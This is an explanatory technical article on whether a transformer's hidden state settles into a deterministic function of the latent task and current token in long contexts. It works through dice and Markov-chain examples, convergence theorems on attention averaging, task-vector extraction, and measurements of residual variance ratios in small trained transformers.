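# Does a transformer's hidden state become a deterministic summary of the task in long contexts, and when does that fail?

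## What would it mean for a hidden state to summarise its context?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. When it reads a long text that comes from one fixed but unstated task, the vector it holds at the latest position may come to depend only on the task and the last token read. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) named this property long-context stability in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial data, measured how nearly the property held, and built one bracket language in which it breaks down. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what happens inside such networks, have relied on something like this property since at least 2023, mostly without stating it.

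### Hidden states and in-context learning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the common "decoder-only" design, in which the model turns every token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each add updates to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. In Yan and colleagues' small models, it has 128 components.

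Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between tokens, because the feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from several positions and adds the result to the current one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a head uses the current position and all preceding ones. This attention is called "causal" because it excludes later positions.

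Nothing in the computation is random once training has ended, so the hidden state at position t is always a deterministic function of the first t tokens. This alone doesn't make it a summary. In long texts, however, the hidden state may come to depend on much less information than those tokens contain.

The reason to expect this is in-context learning, which *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes as a trained model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. The usual example is a prompt of solved cases. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow", although the prompt never states the rule. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) also applies the term to instruction following and even to much of ordinary language modelling. This wider sense is more useful here because a text can reveal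 its task without containing any question-and-answer pairs. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation of the ability, that the model infers a hidden concept shared by all the examples. The term "latent task" refers to this concept.

### A die of unknown bias

In the simplest of Yan and colleagues' experiments, a transformer learns to predict the next roll of a loaded die. Each die is a set of six probabilities picked at random, and each training sequence consists of repeated rolls of one die, chosen afresh for that sequence. The transformer's input is only the rolls, without the identity of the die. The bias of the die is the latent task, z. The rolls are the tokens s_1, s_2 and so on, and the most recent roll, s_t, is the current token.

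The earlier rolls are useful only for working out which die is on the table, so an observer who already knew the bias would not need them.

The die is a special case of a first-order Markov source. A source has this property if, once the task is fixed, the probabilities for the next token depend on the current token and on nothing before it:

P(s_{t+1} | z, s_1, …, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} | z, s_t)

An ordinary die more than satisfies the condition, because even the current roll doesn't affect the next. The current token would matter if the die's odds changed with the face now showing, so that a five was likely after a two and rare after a three. The latent task would then be a table with a row for each of the six faces, listing the odds for the next roll after that face. Yan and colleagues used tables like this in another experiment.

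For any first-order Markov source with K possible tasks, the best possible prediction has a simple form:

P(s_{t+1} = a | s_1, …, s_t) = Σ_k P(s_{t+1} = a | z = k, s_t) · P(z = k | s_1, …, s_t)

The sum runs over the tasks. A predictor can look up the first factor in each term, given the task and the current token. The second factor is the posterior, the probability that an ideal Bayesian reader assigns to that task after reading the context. The tokens before the current one affect the sum only through the posterior. If all the posterior probability is on one task, the sum reduces to a single term, and the ideal predictor needs only that task and the current token.

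The formula describes probabilities, but a hidden state is a vector inside a particular network. Training penalises bad predictions but does not directly penalise surplus information, so a transformer could predict the die perfectly while its hidden state also recorded, say, the third roll. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the inference from the ideal predictor to the hidden state as a hypothesis to test.

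### The definition

Choose one layer and write h_t for the hidden state at position t after that layer. For each task k and token a, let μ_t(k, a) be the average of h_t over all texts that come from task k and have a as their t-th token. Yan and colleagues call these averages cell means. Any hidden state then splits into two parts:

h_t = μ_t(z, s_t) + ε_t

The first part is the cell mean for the actual task and the actual current token. The second part, ε_t, is the remainder, which holds whatever the rest of the context contributes. Long-context stability is the requirement that

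E‖ε_t‖² → 0 as t → ∞

Here ‖ε_t‖² is the squared length of the remainder, and E is the average over tasks and texts, with the network's weights held fixed.

For example, suppose the bag holds two dice, equally likely to be drawn. One is fair, and the other lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Suppose also that the hidden state is a single number, the posterior probability that the die is loaded. Among texts where the die is loaded and the second roll is a six, this number is 0.90 if the first roll was also a six and 0.64 otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so the cell mean is about 0.77, the remainder is about 0.13 or −0.13, and its expected square is about 0.017. By the hundredth roll, more than 99 in 100 texts from the loaded die give a number above 0.999, and the remainder is close to zero.

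The definition compares different texts at the same position, rather than one text at successive positions. If two texts come independently from the same task and share their t-th token, the expected squared distance between their hidden states at t is twice the expected squared remainder for that task and token. Stability therefore means that the hidden states of such texts end up close together. They may still shift together as t grows, because the cell means depend on t and the definition does not require them to converge. Yan and colleagues need a further limit to define a task vector, which is the average hidden state under one task minus the average over all tasks, taken as t grows, "whenever the limit exists".

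The claim also applies to each layer separately. It can hold after the fourth layer and fail after the sixth, so a measurement at one layer does not show whether it holds at another. Transformers process only finite texts, so researchers can only check whether the remainder is small by the end of one. In Yan and colleagues' dice, Markov-chain and regression experiments, the remainder accounted for less than 9 per cent of the hidden-state variance at the last position.

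### What the definition leaves open

The network receives only the rolls as input, not the task z. The experimenter, who generated the texts, knows which die produced each sequence and uses that knowledge to sort hidden states into cells.

Yan and colleagues say the property means that "the model has successfully summarized the context", but the formula alone does not guarantee this. A network that ignored its context would also pass the test. For instance, the vector that enters the first layer encodes only the current token, so its remainder is zero at every position and for every task. Only a separate comparison of the cell means across tasks can show that the hidden state depends on the task.

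Convergence also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. A network could settle on the same state for two different dice, or settle on distinct states and then convert them into the wrong odds. Xu and Fang (2026) prove a closely related convergence result in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*. For input streams whose statistics stay constant over time, and under some further conditions, the final hidden state converges to a deterministic function of the current token, with the context entering only through its covariance. They use this result to explain why language models fall into repetitive loops, a well-known defect.

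Long-context stability also doesn't require linearity. With three dice and six faces there are eighteen cell means, and they can be eighteen unrelated vectors. Stability therefore doesn't imply the stronger claim that each cell mean is the sum of one vector for the task and one for the token. The stronger claim does imply stability, because the cell mean is by construction the best approximation to h_t that uses only the task and the current token, so its error cannot exceed the error of the sum.

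Earlier tokens remain accessible even as the remainder shrinks towards zero, because their hidden states stay at their own positions, where attention in later layers can read them. Even the latest hidden state may retain a trace of the whole context. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all settings of the weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same hidden state at the last position. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. These results are compatible with a shrinking remainder, because it can become tiny without reaching zero.

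### Why task-vector extraction depends on it

Much of the practical interest in this property comes from methods that try to isolate a model's representation of a task as a single vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the hidden state at the final arrow of a prompt of solved examples and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a new query with no examples. The model kept roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10 to 20 per cent when it had neither the examples nor the vector.

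Other researchers average hidden states across many prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first took the mean hidden state at the last token across many prompts for one task. When they added the mean for the antonym task to a middle layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt. They got much stronger effects by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads and summing those averages. Averaging remains standard. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, average over 256 queries. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses averaging for character traits rather than tasks, taking the mean of hidden states over generated responses to obtain vectors for 240 traits.

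Averaging hidden states over many prompts gives a reproducible vector whether or not the individual states lie close together. Take N independent prompts with the same task and the same last token. The mean of their hidden states equals the cell mean plus the mean of N remainders. The expected squared length of that mean remainder is the expected squared length of a single remainder divided by N, so it is 256 times smaller with 256 prompts than with one. But if the hidden states fall into two distant clumps, the average will sit between them, where there may be no hidden state. The average describes the hidden state on any single prompt only if long-context stability, or something near it, holds. This is the sense in which Yan and colleagues say that the extraction methods "implicitly assume" this stability.

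If a vector makes the model perform the task, that is fair evidence that the vector is useful, but weaker evidence that it accurately describes the hidden states scattered around it. Scatter also seems to affect how useful the vector is. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors built by averaging the differences between paired hidden states, using 36 datasets of model behaviours. The vectors changed behaviour more reliably where the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

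Some work has tested this assumption. Hendel and colleagues wrote that their vector should stay stable when the examples change, and they computed 50 vectors per task to check. Vectors for the same task lay closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this finding as a component "largely invariant across prompts for the same task". But separate clusters are not enough to meet the definition, because a cluster can stay equally wide as the prompts get longer. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report a stricter test, on attention heads instead of hidden states. They measured how strongly each head's output is rescaled when examples are present. Over 32 prompts per task, this factor varied by less than a tenth of its mean at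 81 per cent of the sites they examined.

These prompts also resemble the die only loosely. Their last token is an arrow or a similar marker, and the right answer depends on the query word just before it, so even an ideal predictor needs more than the task and the current token. Hendel and colleagues handled this by extracting their vector with a dummy query, "Plum", in place of the real one.

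## Why should a hidden state settle as the context grows?

Two processes could make a hidden state settle as the context grows. First, a longer context contains more evidence about the task, so a network that weighs the evidence properly can identify the task reliably and no longer needs the details of the text. Second, attention averages over tokens, and an average over many tokens varies less from text to text than an average over few. The first process requires a network that has learned to infer the task. Averaging is part of the architecture, so it happens even with random weights.

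### Evidence about the task accumulates

Return to the bag with the fair die and the loaded one, which lands on six half the time. A six is three times as likely from the loaded die as from the fair one, so it multiplies the odds on the loaded die by 3. Any other face multiplies them by 0.6. Logarithms turn these factors into sums. A six adds 1.099 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) to the log-odds, and any other face takes away 0.511. If the die is in fact loaded, the average change per roll is

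½ × 1.099 − ½ × 0.511 ≈ 0.294 nats

If the die is fair, each roll lowers the log-odds that it is loaded by 0.243 nats on average. Whichever die is rolled, the log-odds move towards the correct die on average, as they would for any two dice with different probabilities.

Starting from even odds, the log-odds that the die is loaded average 2.94 after ten rolls of the loaded die, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent. A text with five sixes gives this figure. But a text with three sixes gives only 43 per cent, and about 17 per cent of ten-roll texts from the loaded die have three sixes or fewer. Averaged over all ten-roll texts from the loaded die, the posterior probability that the die is loaded is only 83 per cent.

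This variation shrinks relative to the drift as texts get longer. Between the tenth roll and the hundredth, the average log-odds grow tenfold, to 29.4 nats, while their standard deviation grows only from 2.5 to 8.0. After 100 rolls, about one text in 10,000 from the loaded die still favours the fair one.

For texts from the loaded die, the average probability left on the fair die after t rolls is at most ½ × 0.934^t, a bound that halves about every ten rolls. The number 0.934 measures how much the two dice overlap and is the sum, over the six faces, of the square root of the product of the two probabilities. If a hidden state depended on the context only through the posterior and the current token, and changed smoothly with the posterior, its remainder would shrink exponentially too. Yan and colleagues prove a version of this step, showing that a hidden state that mixes task vectors in proportion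 to the posterior satisfies long-context stability once the posterior concentrates on the true task.

### Finite sets and continuous families of tasks

Exponential convergence depends on the set of tasks being finite, and it is slower when another task closely resembles the true one. Suppose the second die in the bag landed on six 48 per cent of the time, instead of being fair, with the other faces equally likely. Each roll of the loaded die would then add an average of only 0.0008 nats to the log-odds, so the average log-odds would take about 3,700 rolls, instead of ten, to reach the equivalent of 95 per cent.

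A continuous family has no nearest rival, because every die has others with odds as close to its own as one likes. The reader therefore can't single out the right die and has to estimate its odds. Yan and colleagues generate their dice so that every set of six probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, after 100 rolls with 50 sixes, the reader's estimate for the probability of a six is 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared error falls like 1/t, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rolls. A model faces this continuous problem if it must handle any die, but only the finite problem if its rolls always come from the same three dice.

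Many realistic cases combine the two. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study prompts that come from one of a finite number of task families, such as linear functions or some class of curves. Each prompt gives noisy examples of one function from its family. They prove that the ideal predictor's expected squared error is at most the worst-case error of the best method that knows the family in advance, plus an extra error from not knowing the family, which falls exponentially with the number of examples. They assume that each new example, whatever came before it, lowers the log-odds of every wrong family by at least a fixed amount on average, and that there is a limit to how misleading a single example can be.

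In their experiment, a GPT-2-style transformer was trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. With enough training, its error closely followed that of the ideal predictor, and after a few examples came close to that of a predictor that knows which family the function belongs to. In a harder version with three families, noisier examples slowed the identification of the family. This supports the idea that trained networks use evidence roughly as an ideal predictor would, although the results concern their predictions, not their hidden states.

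### Attention takes averages

If an attention head's logits are all equal, the softmax gives each of the t tokens a weight of 1/t. If the head's value vectors also encode each face of the die in its own coordinate, the output is the frequency of each face so far. For a face with probability one half, the standard error of this frequency is 0.1 after 25 rolls and 0.01 after 2,500. Over all six faces of the loaded die, the expected squared distance between the output and the true probabilities is 0.70/t. Two long texts from the same die therefore produce nearly the same output, even though their sequences of rolls differ.

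The current token has a weight of only 1/t in this average, so its influence on the average fades as t grows. The hidden state still depends on the current token because each layer adds its update to the vector already at that position. In heads with unequal weights, the current token also determines the query vector, which the head compares with every earlier position to set the weights.

An ideal reader of dice rolls needs only the frequencies and the number of rolls, because the order gives no information about the bias. Similarly, when examples are independent given the task, reordering them doesn't change the ideal prediction, which is why Wakayama and Suzuki use a transformer with uniform attention in part of their theory. They note that examples that depend on one another may require unequal attention weights.

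A hidden state settles at different speeds depending on whether it averages the rolls or accumulates evidence about which die produced them. After 1,000 rolls, an ideal reader has negligible doubt about whether the die is fair or loaded, but the frequency of sixes still varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.016. A hidden state that stores the frequency will have a remainder that falls like 1/t, while one that stores only the identity of the die can settle exponentially fast. A later layer could convert the frequency into the die's identity. The frequency of sixes tends to 0.50 for the loaded die and 0.17 for the fair one, and the evidence is evenly balanced at 0.32, so a feed-forward network whose output depends only on which side of 0.32 the frequency lies would remove almost all the remaining variation.

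### Unequal weights and the covariance readout

Most heads don't weight tokens equally, and Xu and Fang work out what happens when they don't. Let x_j be the vector that enters the layer at position j. The head multiplies the current vector x_t by a matrix Q to form the query, and multiplies every x_j by matrices K and V to form a key and a value. The attention logit ℓ_j is the dot product of the query with the key at position j, divided by √m, where m is the length of a key. The head's output is then

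y_t = V · (Σ_j e^{ℓ_j} x_j) / (Σ_j e^{ℓ_j})

with both sums running over positions 1 to t. The fraction is a "tilted" average of the inputs, in which those that match the query count for more.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by t turns each into an average over positions. Xu and Fang assume the source is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic, meaning long-run averages along one text equal expected values. Both averages then converge for a fixed query, and so does their ratio. For independent tokens, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) derives the same limit from the law of large numbers.

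The dice example illustrates this limit. Suppose a head weights all rolls equally, except that when the current roll is a six, it gives each six in the text twice the weight of any other roll. The table lists the long-run share of attention on sixes.

| | Current roll is a six | Current roll is another face |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded die | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fair die | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The entries depend on the text only through the die, which sets the frequencies, and the current roll, which sets the weights.

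To get a formula that covers whole classes of inputs, Xu and Fang add an assumption about their distribution. They take it to be elliptical, which means that a linear map can turn it into a distribution that looks the same in every direction from zero. Normal distributions with mean zero are the standard example. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, the output converges to

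γ · V C Kᵀ Q x_t

where γ is a positive number. This is the "covariance readout" of their title. For normal inputs γ is the constant 1/√m, so the output is a linear function of the current vector. For other elliptical inputs γ can depend on the query, and only the direction of the output follows the linear formula.

In one dimension, with Q, K and V all equal to 1 and normally distributed inputs, the formula reduces to the variance times the current value. A current value of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 if the inputs have variance 1, and an output of 2 if they have variance 4. The exponential weights are larger for inputs with the same sign as the current one, which pulls the average further from zero when the inputs are more spread out.

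Xu and Fang tested the formula on an untrained attention head with random weights, using normally distributed inputs of 32 to 256 dimensions. The output aligned increasingly closely with the predicted direction as the context grew. This is good evidence that averaging alone can make an attention output settle, at least for inputs that fit the theory.

### The rate, and what happens across layers

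Xu and Fang also bound how fast the tilted average approaches its limit. Its expected squared error after n tokens is at most

constant × τ × tr(C) / n

Here tr(C) is the total variance of the inputs, summed over their coordinates. The factor τ measures how long tokens keep influencing later ones, and equals 1 when tokens are independent. It must be finite, which requires tokens far apart in the text to be nearly independent, a condition known as mixing. The proof shows that the numerator and denominator of the fraction each have a variance of order 1/n, and that the denominator is rarely close to zero, where a small fluctuation would change the fraction a lot.

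A transformer stacks many such heads, and the vectors that enter the second layer already contain the first layer's errors. Xu and Fang handle this by going up one layer at a time. Suppose that after some layer the hidden state at position t is close to a fixed function of the current input x_t. In the next layer, two errors arise. The new average has its own sampling error, whose expected square is of order 1/t. The query also carries the error from the layer below, but the limit changes smoothly with the query, so this error grows by at most a constant factor. The feed-forward part can enlarge the total by another constant factor. After L layers the result is

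E‖h_t − F(x_t)‖² ≤ constant / t

where h_t is the final hidden state and F is a fixed function that depends on the network's weights and on the covariances at each layer. The hidden state converges to F(x_t), and the expected squared error falls at least as fast as 1/t.

This bound has limited practical use because its constant grows quickly with depth. In a network whose layers add updates to the existing vector, the constant in the proof at least doubles at every layer, so it grows by a factor of more than four billion over 32 layers. Real networks may settle far sooner than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a thousand tokens are enough.

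### Why the limit depends on the task as well as the token

Xu and Fang describe the limit as "a deterministic function of the current token alone" because they analyse a single stream with fixed statistics, which amounts to fixing the task. A collection of texts from different dice is not ergodic. The long-run frequency of sixes is 0.50 in some texts and 0.17 in others, and no text settles at the overall average of 0.33. The theorem therefore has to apply to each task separately. It gives a function F_z for each task z, and these functions generally differ where the covariances differ between tasks. The hidden state then converges to F_z(x_t), which depends on both the task and the current token.

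Xu and Fang show this in a regression experiment. Each token contains an input vector and its output, which are related by a hidden set of coefficients. The covariance between inputs and outputs depends on those coefficients, so each task has its own covariance matrix. Xu and Fang set an attention head's weights by hand so that, as the context grew, its output would approach the result of one step of gradient descent, a standard method that improves an estimate by repeated small corrections. They drew new coefficients for every prompt but kept the weights fixed, so differences between tasks could come only from the context. After a few hundred examples, the output almost exactly matched the prediction for each prompt's task.

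The same experiment shows that a state can settle on the wrong answer. A stack of eight such layers converged to the result of eight steps of gradient descent, as the theory predicts. But with Xu and Fang's step size of 0.01, eight steps cover less than 8 per cent of the distance from zero to the correct coefficients. A longer context would only bring the state closer to this inaccurate limit, whereas more layers or larger steps would move the limit closer to the correct coefficients.

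A more general argument also shows why both the task and the token matter. *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, 2024) treats a transformer as a map that takes a token and a probability distribution over context tokens. For a finite text, this distribution is given by its token frequencies, which approach those of the task as the text grows. If the map is continuous, its output must approach its value for the task's distribution and the current token. This argument doesn't require elliptical inputs, but it gives no explicit formula or rate of convergence. The paper also proves that a single deep transformer can approximate any continuous map of this kind to any chosen precision, for contexts of any length. Settling therefore does not in itself limit how complicated the function of task and token can be.

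### Where the assumptions fail

#### No information about position

In Xu and Fang's model, an attention logit depends only on the contents of two positions and not on the distance between them. This matters for tasks where the order of tokens is informative. For example, a die that repeats its last face half the time and shows each other face a tenth of the time will, in the long run, show every face a sixth of the time, as a fair die does. Since both dice have the same distribution of single tokens, every head in the first layer has the same limit for both. The same is true of deeper layers, because in the limit the vectors they average are also functions of single tokens. The hidden state would settle, but it would not distinguish the two dice, even though they require different predictions.

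In Yan and colleagues' Markov-chain experiment, the transition tables are random, so any two will almost always have different long-run token frequencies. A model could eventually identify the table from these frequencies alone, but the order of the tokens contains further evidence that a model without positions would miss.

A network can use token order through a head that attends to the previous token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single head without positional information cannot learn this attention pattern.

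Its proof uses a text with a start token followed by two copies of one token. The copies have identical keys, so a head that compares only contents must give them equal weight, at most half the attention each. A head with rotary encoding can learn the pattern because its logits also depend on the distance between positions. The proof covers a single head and leaves open what several heads could do together.

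All of Yan and colleagues' models use rotary encoding, so Xu and Fang's theorem doesn't strictly cover them. A head that copies the previous token doesn't average, and its output varies just as much at position 10,000 as at position 10. But if each position holds both its own token and the one before it, a head in the next layer can average over these pairs to estimate how often each face follows every other face. For the hidden state to settle, the copy of the previous token at the current position must still fade or become small compared with everything else.

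#### Attention logits with a limited spread

The 1/n bound requires attention logits with variance at most 1 across positions, and the assumptions on the inputs rule out rare, extreme logits. Together these conditions exclude sharp retrieval. A head that puts 90 per cent of its weight on one token among 10,000 others with equal logits must give that token a logit 11.4 higher than the rest. A value that far above the mean practically never occurs under a normal distribution with variance 1.

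Even a moderate increase in the spread of the logits makes the tilted average much less precise. If the logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted average of a very long text is roughly as precise as an equal-weight average over 37 per cent of its tokens. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure is below 2 per cent.

Without the limit on spread, convergence can still occur, but more slowly. For independent tokens, Boursier and Boyer prove a bound on the squared error that falls as a power of the prompt length, up to a logarithmic factor. The power is smaller when the tokens are more spread out. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) considers the extreme case of a head that attends only to the highest-scoring token. For normally distributed tokens, the error there falls like 1/√(ln n), so halving the error reached at 1,000 tokens would take a trillion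 tokens. The paper also reports that in two pretrained models, BERT and BigBird, the error on long real texts fell more slowly than 1/√n. Xu and Fang's rate therefore looks too optimistic for real text, since their expected squared error of order 1/n corresponds to an error of order 1/√n.

Training could in principle keep increasing an attention head's logits. Boursier and Boyer address this for a single attention layer trained on prompts of independent examples. They prove that its output stays close to the infinite-prompt limit throughout training if the prompts are long enough. No comparable result in this report covers a deep network trained on language.

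#### Stationary and elliptical inputs at every layer

Xu and Fang's multi-layer theorem assumes that the hidden states at every layer, not just the original inputs, are stationary, mixing and elliptical. Hidden states in a text with a beginning cannot be exactly stationary, because an attention head averages over one token at position 1 and a thousand tokens at position 1,000, which changes the distribution of its output. The assumption describes positions far into a long text, so it is close to assuming that the lower layers have already settled.

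The elliptical assumption fails for a die even at the first layer. Six faces give six input vectors, and no invertible linear map can turn six points into a distribution that looks the same in every direction. Xu and Fang acknowledge that they have not derived the assumption from first principles, though they consider it consistent with observations of normalised hidden states. Its failure affects only the covariance formula. The tilted average of six fixed vectors still converges, as the table of attention shares shows, but its limit depends on the frequencies of all six faces, not just on the covariance.

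The assumption that the text itself is stationary is harder to drop, because an average over text whose statistics keep changing may not converge. Xu and Fang note that real prompts may be non-stationary, especially across the turns of a conversation.

### Convergence when the early positions are still unsettled

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) deals directly with the unsettled early positions. In its theory of "double convergence", representations converge both along the context and from layer to layer. Yang, Tanaka and Hu developed the theory to explain experiments in which a language model reads a random walk on a graph of words, and the graph serves as the latent task.

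Convergence along the context has a simple definition. Each word x has a fixed vector v_x at a given layer, and the hidden state at position k must lie within

γ / √k

of the vector for the word at that position, where γ is a constant for that layer. The squared error is then of order 1/k, in line with Xu and Fang's bound. The main theorem on this part states that if the inputs to an attention layer converge in this way, and the attention weights satisfy certain conditions, then the outputs converge too, with a new vector for each word. That vector is an average of the old vectors of related words, weighted by how often the walk visits them. It therefore depends on the graph as well as on the word. The result holds with a probability of at least 0.999 over random walks, and the constant grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

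The proof works because few positions have settled poorly. The error bound at position 100 is ten times the bound at position 10,000, but when the model is at position 10,000, uniform attention gives the first 100 positions only 1 per cent of the total weight. Averaging γ/√j over all positions j up to k gives at most 2γ/√k. An attention layer can therefore double the error bound, but the bound still shrinks as 1/√k.

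The theorem places three conditions on the attention weights:

- The first j of k positions together receive no more than a fixed multiple of j/k of the weight, so attention cannot concentrate on the beginning of the text.
- The current word determines which words may receive any weight, such as the word itself or its neighbours in the graph.
- The weight on each of those words is close to proportional to its frequency in the text, with a deviation of at most order 1/√k.

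A head that always attends to the previous token meets the first condition but breaks the third, because it puts all its weight on one word regardless of how common the others are. Heads that put their weight on the first token are common in language models and break the first condition. Yang and colleagues treat these first-token heads separately. Each one adds the same vector at every position, so it does not interfere with convergence.

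Unlike Xu and Fang, Yang and colleagues don't need elliptical inputs or stationary hidden states. But they take the attention weights as given instead of deriving them from the hidden states, so their theory does not explain why a trained network would satisfy the conditions. They checked the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B on the graph task and found that more than 72 per cent of its attention weight went to the same word, to neighbouring words in the graph, or to the first token. This supports the second condition for most of the weight. They did not measure how evenly heads spread their attention along the text, or whether the weight on each word matched its frequency.

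## Does it settle in small transformers trained from scratch?

The convergence theorems assume conditions that trained transformers don't meet, such as attention without positional information, so only measurement can show whether a trained network's hidden state settles. Yan and colleagues measured this in networks small enough to train in under an hour.

### Three experiments with three tasks each

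Before training each network, Yan and colleagues drew three tasks at random and kept them fixed. Every training text came from one of those three tasks, as did the new texts they used to measure the hidden states. The network can therefore memorise three dice and work out which one produced the text.

In the dice experiment, each text is 128 rolls. In the Markov-chain experiment, each text is 192 tokens from an alphabet of six symbols. The first symbol is equally likely to be any of the six, and each later one is drawn using the task's transition table, whose rows are random sets of six probabilities.

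The latent task in the regression experiment is a list of six coefficients, w. A text alternates between inputs and outputs: x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on. Each input is a list of six normally distributed numbers, and each output is

y = w · x + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Every input counts as one token and every output as another, so a text of 128 tokens contains 64 pairs. The network has to predict each output from the input just before it and the earlier pairs. Yan and colleagues therefore took hidden states only at the inputs.

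| | Dice | Markov chains | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Attention heads per layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Components in the hidden state | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Tokens per text | 128 | 192 | 128 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Texts per step | 128 | 128 | 256 |

The six-layer networks have about 1.2 million weights in their layers, and the regression network has about 3.1 million. On one consumer graphics card, training took 10 minutes for dice, 13 for Markov chains and 50 for regression. The dice network was trained on 3.8 million texts, or about 1.3 million from each die.

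### From hidden states to a ratio

The residual variance ratio is the share of hidden-state variance left unexplained once the task and the current token are known. For dice and Markov chains, the calculation at one layer and one position has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1,024 new texts from each task and record the hidden states.
2. Sort the states into groups by task and current token, which gives 18 groups for three tasks and six tokens, and compute the mean of each group.
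3. Compute the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean (the between-group variance), and the average squared distance of the states from their own group's mean (the within-group variance).
4. Divide the within-group variance by the sum of the two.

Every group has equal weight, so a face that a die rarely shows counts as much as a common one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The hidden state is a single number, there are two tasks and two tokens, and each group contains two texts.

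| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 and 3 (mean 2) | 11 and 13 (mean 12) |
| Task B | 5 and 7 (mean 6) | 15 and 17 (mean 16) |

The overall mean is 9. The group means lie 7, 3, 3 and 7 away from it, so the between-group variance is (49 + 9 + 9 + 49) / 4 = 29. Every state lies 1 away from its group's mean, so the within-group variance is 1. The total variance is 30, and the ratio of within-group to total variance is 1/30, or about 0.033.

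Dividing by the total makes layers comparable even if the hidden states are much larger in some layers than in others. But long-context stability requires the within-group variance itself to shrink to zero, and the ratio could fall only because the total is growing.

Sampling error is a minor concern. With 1,024 texts per task and six tokens, a group contains about 170 states on average. A token with a probability of 1 per cent comes up in only about ten texts, so the scatter measured around the mean of those same ten states is about a tenth too low.

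#### The variant for continuous inputs

In the regression experiment, the current token is a list of continuous numbers, so no two texts share it and grouping is impossible. Yan and colleagues instead fitted a linear formula:

h_t ≈ μ_t + θ_k + B_k x_t

Here μ_t is the overall mean at position t, θ_k is a constant vector for task k, and B_k is task k's matrix for converting the current input into a hidden-state vector. The ratio is the share of variance the formula does not explain.

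This variant can count settled variation as unsettled. If one component of the hidden state were the square of the first input number, the current token would determine it completely, but the best straight line through those values is flat, so the formula would miss all of its variance. Yan and colleagues found something similar in regression networks trained on many extra tasks, where directions in an early layer largely tracked the squared length of the input. The regression ratios are therefore best read as upper limits.

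### The measured ratios

At the last position of the text, the ratios for dice and Markov chains were:

| After layer | Dice | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Second | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Third | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Fourth | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Fifth | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Sixth | 0.004 | 0.005 |

In the regression network, the ratio was 0.075 after the fifth layer, 0.084 after the seventh and 0.061 after the ninth. It was between 0.040 and 0.045 at the three later layers that Yan and colleagues list.

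For dice and Markov chains, the ratio rises over the first few layers and then falls. The initial rise is expected, because the ratio is zero before the first layer and can rise only when attention brings in other tokens. A low ratio after the first layer may therefore mean that attention has brought in little of the context. A low ratio after the sixth layer is stronger evidence that the hidden state has settled, because by then the network must have the information it needs for its prediction.

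In all three experiments, the ratio was also higher at early positions, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the limited evidence about the task. That explanation is plausible early in the text, but it can't account for much of the ratio that remains at the end. For two dice drawn at random as these were, each roll moves the log-odds towards the true die by 5/6 of a nat on average. After twenty rolls, the average log-odds correspond to odds of more than ten million to one. Unless two of the three dice were very similar, an ideal reader would have almost no doubt by roll 128 about which die was being rolled.

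Variation could also remain from sampling noise in averages over the text and from copies of recent tokens. A copy of the previous token, which helps in counting transitions, may be why the Markov-chain ratio reaches 0.071 after the second layer. Grouping that layer's states by the last two tokens instead of one would test this.

### How the current token lowers the ratio

The denominator of all these ratios includes the variance due to the current token. In the invented example, the total of 30 consists of 25 from the token, 4 from the task and 1 left over. If task B produced exactly the same numbers as task A, the total would fall to 26, and the ratio would rise only slightly, from 1/30 (0.033) to 1/26 (0.038), even though the hidden state would contain no information about the task.

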